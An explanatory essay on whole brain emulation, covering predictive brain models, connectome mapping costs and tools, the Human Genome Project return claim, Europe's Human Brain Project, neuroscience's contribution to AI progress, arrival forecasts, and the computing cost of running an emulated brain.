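Other researchers build brain simulations rather than emulations. They leave out the mechanics of cells and train a neural network to predict brain activity from what an animal or person sees and hears. One such model, published in April 2025, was trained on recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, it works for new mice and predicts responses to unfamiliar images. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, compares it to a flight simulator.

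In November 2026 Stanford University launched a similar project for people. The Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person. In the first of ten rounds of experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, then describe what they experienced.

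The project uses two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI scanner locates brain activity well but times it badly, while a helmet of magnetic sensors times it to the millisecond but struggles to locate it (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*). *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, 2026) proposes that a model required to match data from both scanners will show brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, perhaps as finely as electrodes inside the skull.

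The project's first aim is to understand the brain, and treatment comes later. Daniel Yamins, one of its scientists, told Chan that the model should help determine where to disturb a diseased brain to make it healthy. Surgeons could use this, for example, to decide where to place a stimulating electrode.

There are no results yet, because in mid-November the researchers were still waiting for ethics approval to recruit volunteers. But there is reason to doubt the claim about finer detail. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, and many different patterns of activity among them would look the same to a scanner. Better timing rules out some of these patterns but leaves a great many, so the model would have to infer the missing detail from regularities it had learned. Researchers could at least check these inferences against the recordings surgeons sometimes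 make inside the brains of epilepsy patients.

A model can also make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Researchers at York University in Canada tested AI models that were good at predicting how recorded neurons respond to pictures. When they used the neurons to predict the models' internal features instead, the predictions were much worse for many features (WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026)). Some of those features may match neurons that nobody recorded, but others probably have no counterpart in the brain. This mismatch may not matter for predicting the response to a photograph, but it matters a great deal for placing an electrode, because researchers learn nothing about the patient by changing a feature that exists only in the model.

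Neuroscientists disagree about how much such models can explain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps people understand it, and whether understanding requires a model of the body as well. A model can sometimes be useful in medicine without an explanation, just as doctors have used many drugs before anyone knew how they worked. But its predictions must then hold for treatments, and a model trained only on healthy people watching films has no data on how treatments affect the brain.

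Models much coarser than a whole brain emulation already exist for individual patients. UA.News' *Scientists create 6,986 digital brain models to study dementia* reports on a study that divided each person's brain into 90 regions and adjusted a model until it reproduced that person's MRI recordings. The models of people with dementia differed from those of healthy people in several settings, including the balance between signals that excite neurons and signals that inhibit them. The researchers have yet to test whether the models can predict how a patient will change.

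Brain implants that restore speech or movement might benefit sooner. Today's implants need a lot of training data from each new patient, and a researcher writing in UCSF Magazine hopes that a model trained on brain data from many people could make implants work from the first day. *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience* (2025) warns that people often confuse what is technically feasible in research with what is useful in a clinic. The warning applies to all these medical uses, none of which is yet a routine treatment.

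### Tools for other laboratories

Brain mapping has also produced tools that work on other tissue. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak a sample in a gel that swells in water and spreads the cells' contents apart. An ordinary light microscope can then show details that once required an electron microscope. The method helps brain mappers follow thin nerve fibres, and cell biologists use it to look inside malaria parasites. Pathologists have tried it on kidney biopsies because some kidney diseases are hard to diagnose without an electron microscope.

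Neuron-tracing software assigns each point in a three-dimensional image to a cell. People then have to find and correct its mistakes, which is very slow. Asimov Press reports that PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, can check about 67,200 cubic microns of brain tissue an hour, the volume of a cube about 0.041 millimetres wide.

In 2015 computer scientists in Freiburg introduced U-Net, a neural network for outlining structures in biological images, and one of its first tests was to find the boundaries of neurons. U-Net became a standard tool for medical scans, including for outlining tumours, and AI image generators such as Stable Diffusion later used a version of it. U-Net is a good example of a spillover because these later uses benefited people who were not involved in tracing neurons.

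Emulation research deserves only modest credit for better microscopes and tracing software, because the field is tiny and neuroscientists wanted these tools anyway to study ordinary brain circuits. A large emulation programme would mainly add demand for speed, since a slow microscope is adequate for studying one small circuit but not for mapping a human brain.

### Did the genome project return $140 for every dollar?

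Supporters of large brain projects often compare them to the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In April 2013 President Obama launched the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to develop tools for studying the brain, with an initial budget of about $100 million. In a speech that AIP quotes, Obama said that every dollar spent on mapping the genome had returned $140 to the economy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the initiative opened with the same claim, and Knight Science Journalism soon asked whether it was correct.

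The figure comes from a study by the research institute Battelle (2011). A foundation connected to Life Technologies, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, paid for it. Battelle started with the output of American genomics research and genomics companies from 1988 to 2010, which came to $265 billion. It then used a model of how industries buy from each other to add their suppliers' output and the output generated when workers in genomics and at the suppliers spent their wages. Each addition was also worth about $265 billion. Dividing the total of $796 billion by the project's cost of $5.6 billion gives 141.

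Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?* reports the economist Bruce Weinberg's objection that Battelle's method counts the salaries of the people who sequenced the genome as a benefit, when they are a cost of the project. The method turns every dollar of direct output into about $3 of total output, so a project that paid scientists for years and discovered nothing would still be counted as returning roughly $3 for every dollar.

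The costs and benefits also cover different things. As Levitan (2015), in *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers*, points out, the costs stop in 2003 while the benefits continue to 2010. The government spent even more on genomics research after the project ended than it had spent on the project, and the $141 leaves that spending out. With Battelle's own figures, the result changes a great deal:

| Output counted | Federal spending counted | Output per dollar |
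|---|---|---|
| Everything, $796 billion | Genome project only, $5.6 billion | $141 |
| Everything, $796 billion | Project and later research, $12.8 billion | $62 |
| Genomics research and companies only, $265 billion | Project and later research, $12.8 billion | $21 |

Battelle updated the study in 2013. The Scientist reports the new result as $178 per dollar spent, while Levitan puts it at about $66 because he includes the later research spending.

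Even $21 is not a return in the usual sense, because it does not account for what the companies spent or what their workers would have produced in other jobs. Martin Grueber, who worked on the study, told Drake that Battelle had not tried to consider other uses of the money. But a government deciding whether to fund a brain project needs to know what else the money could do.

Economic output may also be the wrong thing to measure. Mike the Mad Biologist (2013), in *The Human Genome Project Is Responsbile for Eleventy Gajillion Dollars*, quotes a report in which the economist Robert Topel rejects GDP as a measure of health research because GDP misses most of the value of longer lives. The genome project could therefore have been worth much more or much less than Battelle's method suggests.

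The falling cost of genome sequencing is better evidence of a spillover. According to Levitan, reading one person's genome cost about $100 million when the project first did it and $4,905 by 2014, a drop of about 20,000-fold. This benefited hospitals, crop breeders, and the biologists who filled the DNA databases that Anthropic's agents searched in 2026.

Cheaper brain mapping would probably have fewer customers than cheaper DNA sequencing. A doctor can sequence a patient's DNA from a blood sample, but a map of the brain's synapses requires preserved tissue, so it can't serve as a routine test for living patients. The tools used to make the maps could spread more widely than the maps themselves, as expansion microscopy already has.

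### Europe's attempt to simulate a human brain

The Human Brain Project is a closer precedent, because its founder, Henry Markram, set out to recreate a human brain on a computer within ten years. The European Union chose it for a billion-euro award. A year later, according to Scientific American, over 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to the project's central vision and Markram's leadership.

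In 2015 a mediation committee accepted much of the criticism. It found that the project's publicity had raised unrealistic expectations, including that the project would simulate the human brain and explain its diseases. The project changed its leadership and put more of its effort into brain atlases, shared data and computing services. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without producing the human brain simulation Markram had promised.

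The shared data and services were still useful. The Transmitter credits the Human Brain Project, the BRAIN Initiative and the Allen Institute with much of the groundwork for today's predictive brain models. The BRAIN Initiative also supported the Fugaku simulation, and the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* reports that the initiative supported the mapping project behind the 2025 mouse model.

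A brain project can miss its main goal and still produce atlases and databases that other people use. These by-products alone are a weak reason to fund one, since the EU could have paid for them directly, but governments might never have offered a billion euros for databases. How much the by-products count in a project's favor therefore depends partly on whether an ambitious goal attracts new money or takes it from other neuroscience.

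### How much AI learns from brains

The most valuable by-product for the growth argument would be an idea that improves AI, because better AI could speed up research in many other fields. Neuroscience has supplied such ideas before. The artificial neuron began as a simplified model of a brain cell. Convolutional networks, which made computers much better at recognising images, borrowed an idea from the visual cortex, where each cell responds to a small patch of the scene.

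Other examples are less clear. Many AI systems learn from the difference between expected and actual rewards, a method that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1988, drawing on psychology and mathematics. Almost a decade later, neuroscientists reported that dopamine cells in the brain seem to signal the same difference, so in that case AI helped to explain the brain. Today's predictive brain models also depend on methods from AI.

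A policy memo from 2026 estimates how much an extra $100 million for emulation research would speed up AI. The AI model Claude wrote most of its appendices, which contain the calculation, so the figures deserve some caution:

time saved = neuroscience's share of AI progress × ($100 million / yearly spending on relevant neuroscience)

time saved ≈ 0.03 × 0.07 years ≈ 0.8 days

The 7 percent corresponds to about $1.4 billion a year spent on research into how the brain computes. The result of this formula doesn't depend on how far away human-level AI is. If AI takes twice as long to develop, the $100 million is half as large a share of neuroscience spending, but neuroscience contributes to twice as many years of progress.

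The 3 percent is a judgement based partly on a list of 20 major advances in AI. Neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the neural network and the convolutional network, and was weakly connected to five. It had no significant influence on the other 13, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its contribution in the past five years looks negligible. The memo also argues that if neuroscience still contributed much, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not spending tens of billions of dollars on it. The memo's most likely value for the share is zero, and the 3 percent is an average that allows for the chance of a higher share.

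Counting the 20 advances equally undervalues the first, the neural network, since most of the others improve on it. But neural networks already exist, so the next $100 million could only pay for undiscovered ideas, such as how people learn a new skill from a few examples. In the memo's optimistic case, neuroscience has a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years, which averages one year per decade, or a share of 10 percent. If emulation research also gets 10 percent of the relevant spending, the time saved rises to almost four days.

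The list may also miss advances that came from working on brain data rather than from theories of how the brain works. U-Net's designers drew little on such theories, but mapping neurons gave them a hard problem and the data to test a solution.

Even a day of AI progress is expensive. The memo estimates that the world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research, so 0.8 days of progress costs between $210 million and $420 million. If that progress is worth what companies pay for it, $100 million of emulation research would bring AI companies benefits worth two to four times its cost. In the memo's pessimistic case, the benefit is $50 million to $100 million, which at best covers the cost. The result depends almost entirely on a share that nobody can measure, but the transfer could be worth paying for even if it hardly changes when human-level AI arrives.

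### When a spillover is a leak

Some people who fear advanced AI consider this transfer a reason to avoid emulation research. To emulate a person, scientists must understand many parts of the brain, and they will understand some long before others. If they work out how the brain learns, AI companies can use the method without waiting for the rest of the emulation. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), which presents a model that predicts human brain activity, already lists better AI systems among its purposes.

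On this view, a finished emulation might make the world safer because it would have a human's values. But the research would speed up AI development throughout, while the safer alternative would arrive only at the end, if at all. Filling the gaps in an emulation with machine learning would make the problem worse, because it is easier to train a program to perform well than to make it work as a human brain does. The result could be a more capable AI rather than a more faithful copy.

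The strength of this argument also depends on how much the research speeds up AI, which is uncertain. If $100 million speeds up AI by only a day, it can't do much harm in this way either. But an average of 0.8 days could mean a chance of about 1 in 2,400 that the research speeds up AI by five years, and even that may be too high for someone who thinks such a jump could be catastrophic. However, AI companies have come this far with hardly any help from recent neuroscience, and they are now advancing so quickly that an idea borrowed from it would save them less time.

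Different kinds of emulation research also carry different risks. A better microscope or a coarse model of a dementia patient's brain gives AI companies little to copy. Even people who make this argument accept that mapping the brain's wiring might do more good than harm, as long as researchers don't work out how the brain learns. Research on plasticity is harder to judge, because the Fugaku model would need it to show how a brain changes during Alzheimer's disease, but it is also what an AI company would most want to borrow.

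A project could try to keep such findings secret until it had a complete emulation, but they would probably leak over many years of work by a large staff. If they stayed secret, doctors and other scientists would also have to wait for them.

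## How hard it would be to emulate a human brain

To emulate a human brain, researchers would have to map its wiring, find out how its neurons behave, and combine both in a model that runs on a computer. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, all three kinds of work have advanced substantially since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Mapping has the clearest path to a human brain, mainly because scientists can map dead tissue and take as long as they need.

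### Mapping the wiring

A *connectome* is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, technicians first fill the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure. They then cut it into very thin slices, image each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to align the images and follow every neuron from one slice to the next. The images must be sharp enough to show the gap between two neurons at a synapse, which is 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, so each point in the image usually represents a cube 10 to 20 nanometres across.

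The first connectome, published in 1986, was of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons. It took 15 years, partly because the researchers traced the neurons by hand on printed images with coloured pens. In today's money, it cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron.

Tracing neurons is difficult because rare errors add up. A nerve fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. A program that followed the fibre correctly from one image to the next 99.99 percent of the time would have less than a 1 percent chance of reaching the end without a mistake, so people have to proofread the result. For fruit flies, software has cut the work from about 11 hours per neuron to 19 minutes, but some mouse neurons still take around 40 hours. In the cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers have mapped,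 proofreaders spent over three and a half hours on each neuron, and the original release included only 104 finished cells out of about 16,000. At that pace, a whole human brain would take 150 million people working full-time for a year. PATHFINDER, Google's tracing tool, made proofreading 84 times as fast in one test, which would reduce this to about 1.8 million people.

Cost estimates for mapping a mouse brain have fallen quickly for the same reason. According to Schons's Asimov Press essay, a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of a mouse connectome at $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and estimated that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million.

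PATHFINDER can't account for the whole difference. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84 leaves $83 million to $250 million, and imaging would still add at least $200 million. Imaging also has to get much cheaper for the total to reach $100 million. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome will cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, which fits this calculation better.

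Expansion microscopy could make imaging cheaper because it works with ordinary light microscopes. It can also colour particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish. In one demonstration, a standard light microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Another light microscope collects data 56 times as fast, but its images are not yet sharp enough to trace every neuron. If it could produce sharp enough images at that speed, 1,600 of them could image a human brain in ten years. At today's price of up to $250,000 each, they would cost about $400 million. By comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the same job would take 30,000 electron microscopes, and advanced ones cost between $500,000 and $10 million each.

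The nonprofit E11 Bio has developed a way to make neurons easier to trace. It uses viruses to deliver genes that make each neuron produce its own combination of up to 18 marker proteins. Software can then recognise a neuron on both sides of a damaged slice, and in a test on mouse tissue it traced neurons eight times as accurately as with a single colour. But the viruses have to reach nearly every neuron, and one of the better ones reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells when injected into the blood. A human donor would also have to receive the viruses while alive, because dead cells can't make the proteins.

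### From fly to mouse to human

The fastest electron microscopes record about 200 million image points a second once downtime is included. At that speed and a resolution of 10 nanometres, the three brains compare as follows:

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw images | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2.4 billion terabytes |
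| Time on one microscope | about 2 days | about 80 years | about 190,000 years |

A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but its brain has 12,500 times the volume. Each mouse neuron therefore takes up about 25 times as much tissue, and its long branches are harder to trace. From mouse to human, the number of neurons rises about 1,200-fold and the volume 2,400-fold, so the tissue per neuron only doubles. The cost per neuron of mapping fly and fish brains is therefore a poor guide to the cost in mice, but the cost of a mouse connectome would be a fairly good guide to the cost of a human one.

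At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. For a whole connectome to cost about $1 billion, the price would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Scaling up the mouse estimate a thousandfold, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, or a little over $1 per neuron, and each later one tens of billions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the research behind Schons's essay, shows the price heading towards about $1 per neuron by 2030. That would be a hundredfold fall in about five years, whereas the previous 165-fold fall took almost four decades and happened in much smaller brains.

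The raw images of a human brain would fill about 15 percent of the world's digital storage, but the best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons. Nothing in physics rules out mapping a human connectome, which would mostly require many microscopes, factories to build them, and years of steady funding.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Scientists have had the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years, but nobody has emulated the worm. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains part of the reason. A connectome shows how many synapses connect each pair of neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires.

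Some signals also travel outside the wiring, because neurons release chemicals that affect cells they don't touch. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate individual neurons in worms' heads and measured the response for more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. Because of these chemicals, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring.

Researchers estimate the missing values by adjusting a model until its neurons behave like recorded ones. But very different values can reproduce the same recordings. Suppose neuron B always fires just after neuron A. A might make B fire, or a third neuron might trigger both, with B responding slightly later. Longer recordings of the same behaviour won't show which is true, but activating A alone will. Researchers can do this in animals whose neurons they have genetically altered to respond to light.

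Nobody has recorded every spike from at least 90 percent of any animal's neurons at the same time. The best experiments cover about 80 percent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the neurons in worms. Most experiments use fluorescent sensors that brighten when a neuron is active, and typically take one to thirty images a second. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so several can blur together or go unnoticed. Worms are hard to record despite their small size because they twist as they crawl, and the software loses track of which neuron is which. Researchers have recorded less than a third of the neurons in freely moving worms.

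In a mouse, researchers have imaged about a million neurons near the surface of the brain twice a second, or two million measurements a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second in a mouse and about 17 trillion in a human. Recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, recording a whole mouse brain would become possible in about 55 years and a human one in about a century. These estimates are optimistic because light scatters in brain tissue, and today's microscopes can't resolve individual cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Electrodes reach deeper, but each one damages the tissue it passes through. In humans, doctors have recorded about 100 neurons at once during brain surgery, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

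For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose inferring how neurons behave from their structure. Scientists would record as many neurons as possible in small animals, then map the same brains with their molecules labelled. They would look for rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour and apply those rules to a mouse or human brain that they can map but not record. There is some evidence that this could work, since the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in slices of mouse cortex.

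It is much less certain that rules from one species will hold in another. Most worm neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage rather than spikes, and a fly's brain is organised very differently from ours. Mouse brains are a better guide, and one project has recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the surrounding cubic millimetre. But a cubic millimetre is only 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain, and neurons elsewhere may follow different rules.

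Another option is to train a neural network directly on recordings of neural activity, without modeling the biology. One group pooled data from 284 worms and could predict the activity of their neurons for up to about 20 seconds. The way its errors shrank as it added data implies that predicting two minutes would require about 8,400 worms. This approach might work for an animal that is cheap to breed and nearly identical from one individual to the next, but people are neither.

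### Learning over hours and days

A brain changes at several speeds as it works. A busy synapse can weaken or strengthen for a few seconds as it uses up and replaces its transmitter. Other changes last for hours or days and probably underlie most learning and memory. Over weeks, neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones.

Scientists understand the fastest processes best. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how a neuron's voltage rises into a spike, and modellers still use them. For lasting changes, modellers commonly use a rule in which a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires a few hundredths of a second before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. This rule doesn't match experiments in which neurons fire in rapid bursts. More elaborate rules fit those experiments better, but nobody knows whether they describe what happens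 in a brain during an ordinary day.

Most large brain models avoid the problem by fixing the strength of each synapse in advance. Such a model can react to a smell or an image, but the experience leaves no lasting trace. An em of a chemist built this way might answer a question sensibly and have no memory of it an hour later. Today's AI systems also keep most of their connections fixed while they work, but they can reread a long written record of what they have done. A brain stores memories largely by changing its synapses, so an em with fixed synapses could take notes, as people with severe amnesia do, but it could never become more skilled at its job.

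The rules for how experience changes synapses over hours and days are probably the largest unknown in emulating a brain, because they are so hard to measure. Scientists need to see the same synapse before and after it changes. The methods that show synapses and their molecules in full detail work only on dead tissue, so they give a single picture. Scientists can image the same neurons in a living animal day after day with microscopes, but this reveals little of the chemistry inside. That chemistry matters because sleep, stress, hormones and many psychiatric drugs all affect how people learn.

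Errors in these rules would also appear slowly and could grow very large. If a rule strengthened a synapse by an extra 1 percent each day and nothing corrected it, after a year the synapse would be nearly 38 times as strong as it should be. Real brains have mechanisms that limit such growth, but a model would have to reproduce those correctly too. A one-minute test would miss this kind of error, and researchers might discover it only after running an emulation for months.

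The rules are probably similar from one person to the next, as most human biology is, so scientists might have to discover them only once. They would still have to map every new brain from the beginning.

### What present models can do

Zanichelli and colleagues list what a model must include to count as even a minimal emulation, including a complete and accurate connectome, neurons divided into several compartments, realistic chemical signalling and full plasticity. They rated the major brain models on ten such features, and none did well on all of them.

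The best worm models reproduce a little of a worm's behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates a crawling worm, but signals flow only from the nervous system to the body, so the simulated worm gets no sensory feedback from its movements. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the nervous system. Its simulated worm senses a chemical in the water and zigzags towards it. The model includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its builders checked only five of them against direct electrical recordings. They chose synapse strengths that would make the network's activity match recordings from real worms. The model cannot learn to associate a smell with food, as a real worm can, or learn anything else.

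Fruit fly models benefit from a detailed connectome with far more neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this connectome into a simple working model. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and adjusted only one parameter for the whole brain. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the signal spread to the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments on real flies, 91 percent were correct. This is strong evidence that wiring alone explains much of a simple reflex. But the model's neurons stay silent until something activates them, while a real brain is always active.

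Eon Systems, the start-up where Shiu works, used this model for the simulated fly it announced in March 2026. According to Futurism, the insect in the video walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The brain map Eon used does not include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so other software had to turn the brain's signals into leg movements. The video therefore doesn't show how much of the walking comes from the copied brain.

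The evidence on recording suggests that emulating a mouse brain would take more than scaling up the work on flies, though Eon's co-founder says the question is now "one of scale, not of kind". Researchers have the fly's complete wiring diagram, or connectome, and can test a fly model by activating almost any neuron they choose. They have no connectome for a mouse and no way to record most of its brain, so they would have to infer how most of its neurons behave. Nobody has yet done this for a whole brain of any size.

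More fly demonstrations followed in September 2026, soon after the Janelia research institute in the United States released a connectome of a male fly that includes the nerve cord. People posted videos of fly brains playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom or steering a robot. Mineault looked at how they worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The developer of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was trained too closely on one song and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what the fly saw. Other developers attached a flexible, trainable program to the connectome, or trained the connectome's own settings. With enough training, such a system could learn to play whether or not the fly's wiring helped.

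A simple test would be to scramble the wiring and retrain the system. If it plays the game just as well, the connectome contributed nothing. Researchers ran a similar test on a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, trained to detect motion. Its performance depended strongly on the correct wiring, and it also reproduced known properties of real neurons that it had not been trained to match. Results like these are better evidence of progress towards emulation than a fly model that plays a game.

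### Why a model the size of a brain is not an emulation

Human-scale models are further from emulation than fly models, although they are far larger. The wiring of the Fudan University model, for example, comes from scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing about two million neurons on average. The scans show roughly how strongly the cubes are connected, and the researchers filled in the individual connections at random within those limits. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a person's brain scans, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. However, a vast number of different wirings would have matched the scans equally well.

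A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has since shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann quotes the project's leader, Markus Diesmann, as saying that large networks can do things that small ones can't. If so, full-size experiments are worthwhile even with invented wiring. But Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex points out that simulating a network as large as the brain doesn't amount to simulating the brain itself. A person's memories and skills depend on which connections their brain has, and nobody knows this for any human brain.

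### How much detail is enough?

All these models leave things out, as any model must. What matters is whether they leave out something the brain needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap describes eleven levels of detail, from whole brain areas down to quantum effects in molecules. The main ones can be grouped as follows:

| Level | What the model tracks | What a scan would have to show |
|---|---|---|
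| Groups of neurons | Average activity of each group | Connections between brain areas |
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires | Every synapse and its strength |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents along each neuron's branches | The shape of every branch and its ion channels |
| Chemistry of the cell | Amounts of transmitters, proteins and other substances | Many kinds of molecule throughout the brain |
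| Single molecules | How individual molecules move and react | Nearly everything |

The aim is to find the least detailed level that still works, beyond which more detail no longer makes the emulation more accurate. Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap expected this level to be near the middle of the table. The choice of level affects every other part of the project. Simulating a simple spiking neuron takes as few as four calculations per millisecond of brain activity, while simulating one with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations can take over a thousand, and dividing it into many compartments multiplies that number. At the level of single molecules, even powerful computers can usually simulate only a few millionths of a second of activity in a tiny part of one cell.

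The choice also determines what to look for in the tissue. If an emulation needs the locations of 30 kinds of molecule, the images take up 30 times as much space. Before compression, the images of a human brain would take up more than four times all the world's digital storage. Schons worries that scientists might find they need hundreds of kinds. If a project discovered this after a scan that destroyed the person's brain tissue, it could not recover the missing information.

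The safest way to find out is to build models of small animals at several levels of detail and see when leaving something out makes the predictions worse. A model with identical neurons was enough for a fly's feeding reflex. Learning or courtship may need much more detail, and a level that is sufficient for a fly may not be sufficient for a person. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to test the models. ZAPBench, one of the best tests, measures how well a model predicts thirty seconds of a zebrafish larva's brain activity from the previous ten, which is far too short a period to test learning. Other scientists have proposed testing whether a virtual animal behaves like a real one in new surroundings, but a simulation could pass that test without emulating the animal's brain.

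### When it might happen

The level of detail was also one of the main uncertainties in an early attempt to forecast emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing the unknown quantities at random. In each one, the computer drew a required level of detail, a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion for computing, a future trend in computer prices, and dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. The emulation arrives when the last of its requirements is ready:

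arrival date = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

Among the futures in which emulation arrived, the median arrival date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent were before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be ready in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

In a fifth of the futures, computers never became powerful enough, so the chance of emulation by 2064 was only about 40 percent. The figures also depend heavily on the inputs. An earlier version of the model, with different data on computer prices, gave a median of 2059, but emulation never arrived in 51 percent of its futures, and neuroscience was the most common bottleneck. Sandberg described the forecast as largely a combination of his own guesses and advised readers to be very skeptical of it.

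Researchers now worry less about hardware, partly because computers have improved and partly because researchers now assume simpler neurons than Sandberg did. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. If emulating a human brain requires much finer detail, hardware could become the main obstacle again.

In the Asimov Press essay, Schons estimates that an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, could arrive in three to eight years for around $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these estimates optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, and delays could add ten years for the mouse and twenty to fifty for the human.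 The range for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to the end of the century, which covers most of Sandberg's distribution.

Schons's own figures suggest that the budget for emulating a human brain is low. Simple extrapolation from the mouse puts the cost of mapping the first human brain at about $100 billion, which is more than Schons allows for the whole emulation. The estimates are consistent only if mapping becomes several times cheaper than this extrapolation implies, or if the true budget is near the top of the range. AI could make the tracing almost free, but Schons doubts that it can speed up the chemistry and handling of tissue to the same extent.

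A recent survey gives earlier dates, but it covers digital minds of any kind, not only brain emulations. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts when a computer would first have subjective experience, with a capacity for wellbeing at least roughly equal to a person's. The median answers were a 20 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. The experts thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system.

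The survey therefore gives only a loose upper limit on the chance of emulation. Someone who believes a human emulation would be conscious should think one no more likely by 2050 than a digital mind of any kind, and less likely if AI systems may become conscious first. Even that limit may be too high, because people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably overrepresented in the sample.

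Schons's date for a human emulation is also for something less than Hanson's ems, which are copies of particular people. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because scientists will have to combine data from many brains. A generic brain would lack a chemist's training, which is stored in the connections of an individual chemist's brain. Its owners would have to teach it, and it could learn only if researchers had already worked out the rules of plasticity. Copying a trained chemist would avoid the teaching but require a scan good enough to preserve everything the chemist had learned.

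## What an emulated worker would cost, and whether AI would come first

Even if researchers managed to emulate a trained chemist, the emulation would add to innovation only if its work were worth more than the cost of the computers it ran on. To speed up the whole economy, emulations would have to be cheap enough to run in very large numbers and arrive before another machine could do the same work for less.

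### From synapses to dollars

The 2026 memo that estimated how little emulation research would speed up AI, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, also works out what an emulation would cost to run. It starts from a fairly detailed model with 86 billion neurons, each divided into five compartments, and 170 trillion synapses that weaken and recover as they are used. The computer updates the whole model 10,000 times for each second of brain activity:

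neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 0.03 × 10^19 operations a second

synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second

The memo measures hardware in H100s, the Nvidia chips that AI companies use in data centres, which rent for about $2 an hour each. Each chip can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind a brain model needs, so the arithmetic alone would take 209,000 chips. Fetching every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would take between 400,000 and a million.

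Most of this work would be wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so nothing happens at a given synapse in more than 99.9 percent of the updates. An *event-driven* program does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives, then calculates in one step how the synapse has changed since the last one. If each neuron fires once a second, a synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. But the neurons still need constant updates, because their voltages change between spikes, so the total number of operations falls by a factor of only 10 to 50.

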